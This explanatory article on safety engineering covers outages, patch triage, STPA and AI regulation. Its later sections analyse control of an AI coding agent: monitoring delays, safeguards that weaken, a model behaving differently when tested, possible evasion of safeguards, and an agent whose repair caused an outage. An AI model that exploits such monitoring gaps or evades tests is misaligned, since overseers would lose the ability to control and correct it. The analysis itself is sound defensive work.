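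The drawback of removing a stock is that it makes the plant more tightly coupled, because the stock lets one half keep running while the other half stops. This is still worthwhile if a stoppage only costs money and a leak kills people. Experts can inform but not settle the question of how much efficiency to give up for safety. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from Alvin Weinberg.

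Unused code can also be a hazard. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, stopped using one of its order-handling functions in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2012 the firm introduced new software that reused the signal that had once started the old function, and a technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran the old function, which kept trading because it no longer detected when an order was complete. In 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades and lost more than $460 million. The signal could not have started the old function if Knight had deleted it in 2003.

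Deleting code requires care because another program may still use it. Engineers can switch a function off, wait for complaints, and delete it if none come. The wait has to cover rare uses, so engineers should wait more than a year before deleting a function that might help with annual tax returns.

Removing a safeguard can leave the hazard in place. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, left out the hardware locks that had prevented overdoses on earlier models and relied more heavily on software to prevent them. The machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) links the accidents to overconfidence in the design, which led people to discount early incidents.

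### Limiting how far a fault spreads

A company can serve all its customers with one large system or divide them among ten smaller ones. Suppose each system, large or small, fails once in ten years. The large system then causes an outage for everyone once a decade, while the small ones together cause about one outage a year, each affecting a tenth of the customers. The average customer has the same number of outages either way, but if the small systems fail independently, they will almost never all fail at once. A hospital that loses its service can then send patients to one that still has it. Dividing the system replaces rare, large failures with frequent, small ones, which is the reverse of the trade Cook described, and it gives engineers more practice at recovery.

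The company has more equipment to run, but fewer things must work for any one customer. The main drawback is that each small system needs its own spare capacity. Interactions between the systems also have to be limited. Dulac and colleagues note that air traffic control carefully limits how sectors interact, for instance when one controller hands a plane to another.

Separating systems fails if they all run the same faulty software and take on each other's traffic, as happened in Microsoft's November outage. Companies therefore need to update the systems one at a time, and sometimes let one fail rather than send its traffic to the rest.

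Engineers can also design a service to keep running on its last good settings if it can't load new ones. During the AWS outage of October 2025, customers had trouble starting new servers, but those already running kept going. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, lacked this protection on 18 November 2025. A database change doubled the size of a file that helped its software recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software and made many websites unreachable for about three hours, until engineers restored an earlier version. If the software had kept using the old file when the new one failed to load, most visitors might have noticed nothing.

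However, old settings gradually become wrong. For example, a former employee might still have access. Somebody also has to notice that the updates have stopped, which probably requires an alarm. The alarm is an added layer, but the service can run for a while without it.

### Undoing a change

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a few machines and watch for trouble before installing it on the rest. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were protecting customers from the React2Shell flaw. They released the main change gradually, but it didn't work with an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off through a system that sent the new setting to every server within seconds. The setting triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for years, and the outage hit customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. Engineers reversed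 the setting, ending the outage after about 25 minutes.

Unlike most of the November 2026 outages, this one has a well-documented link to an urgent security fix. It also suggests that being able to undo a change quickly can matter as much as releasing it cautiously. Microsoft released its July fix gradually, but had no quick way to reverse it months later.

The FAA adopted a form of staged release after the computer system that sends safety notices to pilots failed in January 2023. According to Fox Business' *After airline flight chaos, lawmakers look to fix FAA's flawed NOTAMS*, contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup, and the failure disrupted 11,000 flights. The FAA began staggering updates to keep a fault in one database from reaching the other, and required two people to be present during routine maintenance. The ground stop of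 November 2026 involved a different network, so it is not evidence that these changes failed.

A staged release catches only faults that appear quickly on the first machines. The first group should therefore include some of the newest and busiest machines, even though a failure there would be more inconvenient.

Undoing a change can do harm too, if nobody has tested how to undo it. When Knight's engineers tried to stop the unwanted trades, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then also began running the old function. Some other changes can't be reversed unless somebody has kept a copy of the original data.

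Recovering from a large failure also requires large-scale practice. Facebook had regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre or a whole region, but on 4 October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected all its data centres from one another. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and all of them did. Engineers lost many of their usual tools, and physical security slowed them when they went to the data centres.

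Facebook's outage lasted about six hours. The drills helped because they had taught staff to restore services gradually and avoid a surge in traffic and electricity use. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing the whole network between its data centres. A drill on that scale could cause an outage, though the company could schedule it for a quiet hour with experts standing by.

### Working without the automation

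People can prepare a fallback without predicting what will go wrong. As Dulac and colleagues point out, nobody needs to list every way a ship could sink before giving it lifeboats. A fallback adds equipment or a procedure, but with one in place the automation no longer has to work all the time.

In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged control equipment, so workers were still operating some breakers manually more than two months later. Manual operation worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had enough people who knew how to use them. A company that had automated its substations and cut those jobs would have had a much longer blackout.

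Suppose a control room has 20 operators, and each spends one shift in 20 practicing running the plant by hand. Together, they spend about one full-time operator's hours on practice, and their mistakes could cause accidents. A simulator avoids that danger but may leave out some of the surprises of a real plant. Managers can easily cut the budget for practice, because nobody notices the loss of skill until the next emergency.

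The fallback also has to be independent of the system it replaces. Paper forms are little use if the only instructions for filling them in are on the failed network. If a hospital can treat only 60% of its usual patients using paper forms, its staff should decide in advance which treatments can wait.

### Patching the riskiest flaws first

Organisations can make fewer hurried changes by choosing which flaws to patch first. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had blamed November's outages on a rush of patches. Two senators wrote that testing and installing patches can take weeks or months, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

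In June 2026 the main American civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on the others. It gave them four questions to ask about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Have attackers already exploited the flaw?
- Can attackers fully automate the attack?
- Would the attack give them control of the system?

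If the answer to at least three of the questions is yes, the agency has three days to patch the flaw, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. Some other flaws can wait until the next system upgrade. The first question also gives agencies a reason to remove systems from the public internet if they don't need to be there.

Some of the best evidence for triage comes from FIRST, an international association of security teams. It publishes a statistical model called EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In figures from 2023, a team that patched every flaw with a high severity score would have patched 57% of flaws and covered 82% of those that attackers exploited. A team that patched only the flaws EPSS rated at a 10% chance or higher would have patched 2.7% of flaws and covered 63% of those exploited.

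Suppose an organisation has 1,200 patches to install, and that a rushed patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage and a tested one 0.2%. Rushing them all would cause about 12 outages. Rushing only the 2.7% and testing the rest would cause fewer than three. But if attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of the flaws, or about 17, roughly six of those 17 would stay open while their patches were tested.

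The 2023 figures may also be too optimistic now, because EPSS is trained on past attacks and AI could make it easy to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore. Triage still adds no technology to the systems themselves, but the rankings need frequent updating.

### Leveson's STAMP and STPA

Engineers can choose among these remedies more easily if they know where a system could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, who criticised Perrow for overlooking alternatives to redundancy, developed a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, an accident is a failure to keep a system within safe limits, rather than a chain of component failures.

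The model's basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. It chooses commands based on its picture of that state, so a wrong picture can lead to a harmful command. MCAS, for example, pushed the nose down because it received a false reading of the wing's angle. Loops are also arranged in a hierarchy. Pilots control a plane, an airline controls how pilots train, and a regulator sets rules for the airline.

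System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to look for dangers before an accident:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or too late.
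4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action, and then change the design to prevent it.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. The AWS outage of October 2025 began this way, when a clean-up and an update each worked as intended but ran at the wrong time.

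STPA does not guarantee a simpler system, because engineers could respond to every danger it reveals by adding a monitor. It also takes time and judgement, and two teams can reach different results.

### STPA for an AI coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They identified six losses and eight hazards, and followed one hazard in detail:

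| Step | What they found |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy |
| Control structure | The controllers are a safety team, a software engineer and the agent; the process they control is the company's code |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output |
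| Possible causes | The decision takes too long to approve, or the warning arrives late |
| Safety requirement | If the model outgrows its safeguards, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model |

The shutdown command works in this example, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for a fast agent. Public documents from AI companies also describe monitoring that happens after the agent finishes a session, when its code may already be in use.

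A company could hold each change until the existing monitor has checked it, rather than add a faster monitor. This would delay each change by up to half an hour but add no new component. The company could also let the safety team stop an agent and seek approval afterwards. Some gaps can be closed without technology. For example, the documents name somebody who can expand an agent's use, but nobody who can restrict it.

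Carlucci and colleagues used another method to examine how safeguards weaken in ordinary use. Exceptions to the rules build up, and monitors stay tuned to the old model after a new one arrives. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. People also delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. This removes a safeguard and leaves the hazard, as with the Therac-25, even though it may look like healthy simplification.

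These problems, like the gaps in code review, may exist only in the public documents. The researchers also used language models to suggest causes of unsafe actions, and this may have influenced what they considered. They did not rank the dangers, because companies don't publish the figures needed to estimate how likely each one is.

### Do these methods suit trained systems?

Kroll and colleagues argue that traditional safety methods are still useful for AI. Engineers specify what a relay should do, whereas an AI model learns much of its behaviour from training, and nobody can list everything it might do. But AI accidents, they say, grow out of the same rushed work, bad incentives and poor communication as earlier disasters with other technologies. They also criticise the AI industry for adding filters and guardrails while neglecting designs that avoid the hazard altogether.

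Barrett and colleagues are more cautious. They think older methods of hazard analysis fit AI poorly because those methods assume stable, programmed behaviour. They consider STPA more suitable, but leave open whether it could work for AI at least as capable as people. STPA also doesn't address how to give a model the right aims. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA in its standard form, but had to adapt their other method, which assumed that technology behaves consistently. That method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards.

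The safety requirement in the table is hard to meet because a company can't be sure that its safeguards match a model's abilities if the model behaves differently when tested. STPA can show that the company needs to know the model's actual abilities, but not how to find them out. Kroll and colleagues set aside questions about hypothetical future AI, so they do not answer this objection for models much better at evasion than today's.

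Engineers can still treat the model as unpredictable and limit the damage it could do. If an agent has no access to a live system, it cannot delete that system, whatever it learned in training. Amazon could have prevented its December 2025 outage this way without knowing how Kiro chose its repair. This applies Kletz's approach to permissions, and it works as long as the agent can't get around the limits. The limits also make the agent somewhat less useful, because it can't repair a system it can't access.

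### What laws encourage

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep an electricity network safe. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their results and stop them safely. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it.

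Article 14 encourages fallbacks but also adds human checks. The coding-agent example shows that a stop button is not enough if the warning arrives late.

Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one optional way to make a system robust. On its own, this encourages adding more layers. Article 9 tends to discourage them, because developers are to eliminate or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, and add controls for those that remain.

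These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

In response to the November outages, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the US House on 18 November. The bill would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* covers a companion bill on AI agents, and MeriTalk's *House Bill Looks to Improve Pentagon’s Data Recovery Efforts* covers an earlier bill on recovering military data. Senator Mark Warner has proposed making companies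 disclose AI-related risks, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026).

| Measure | What it would do | Simpler systems or more layers? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's patching order (June 2026) | Makes agencies fix the riskiest flaws first | Fewer hurried changes |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (House bill) | Creates a board to investigate major incidents | Depends on what the board recommends |
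| AI INSIGHT Act (House bill) | Helps agencies limit each AI agent's access, monitor it and shut it off | Both: less access, but more monitoring |
| National Defense Data Resilience Act (House bill) | Makes the Pentagon set deadlines for restoring data | Better recovery, probably with more backup technology |
| Warner's disclosure proposal | Makes companies disclose AI-related risks | Neither directly |

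The ROOT CAUSE board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. This could encourage companies to discuss their mistakes openly. The board could also collect figures that are now missing, such as how often emergency patches cause outages. But a majority of members would have to vote for each investigation, and an outage without an attacker, like Microsoft's, might not qualify.

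Investigators who study only failures will also tend to notice missing safeguards more than unnecessary ones. The board could partly correct for this by asking in every investigation what the organisation could have removed.
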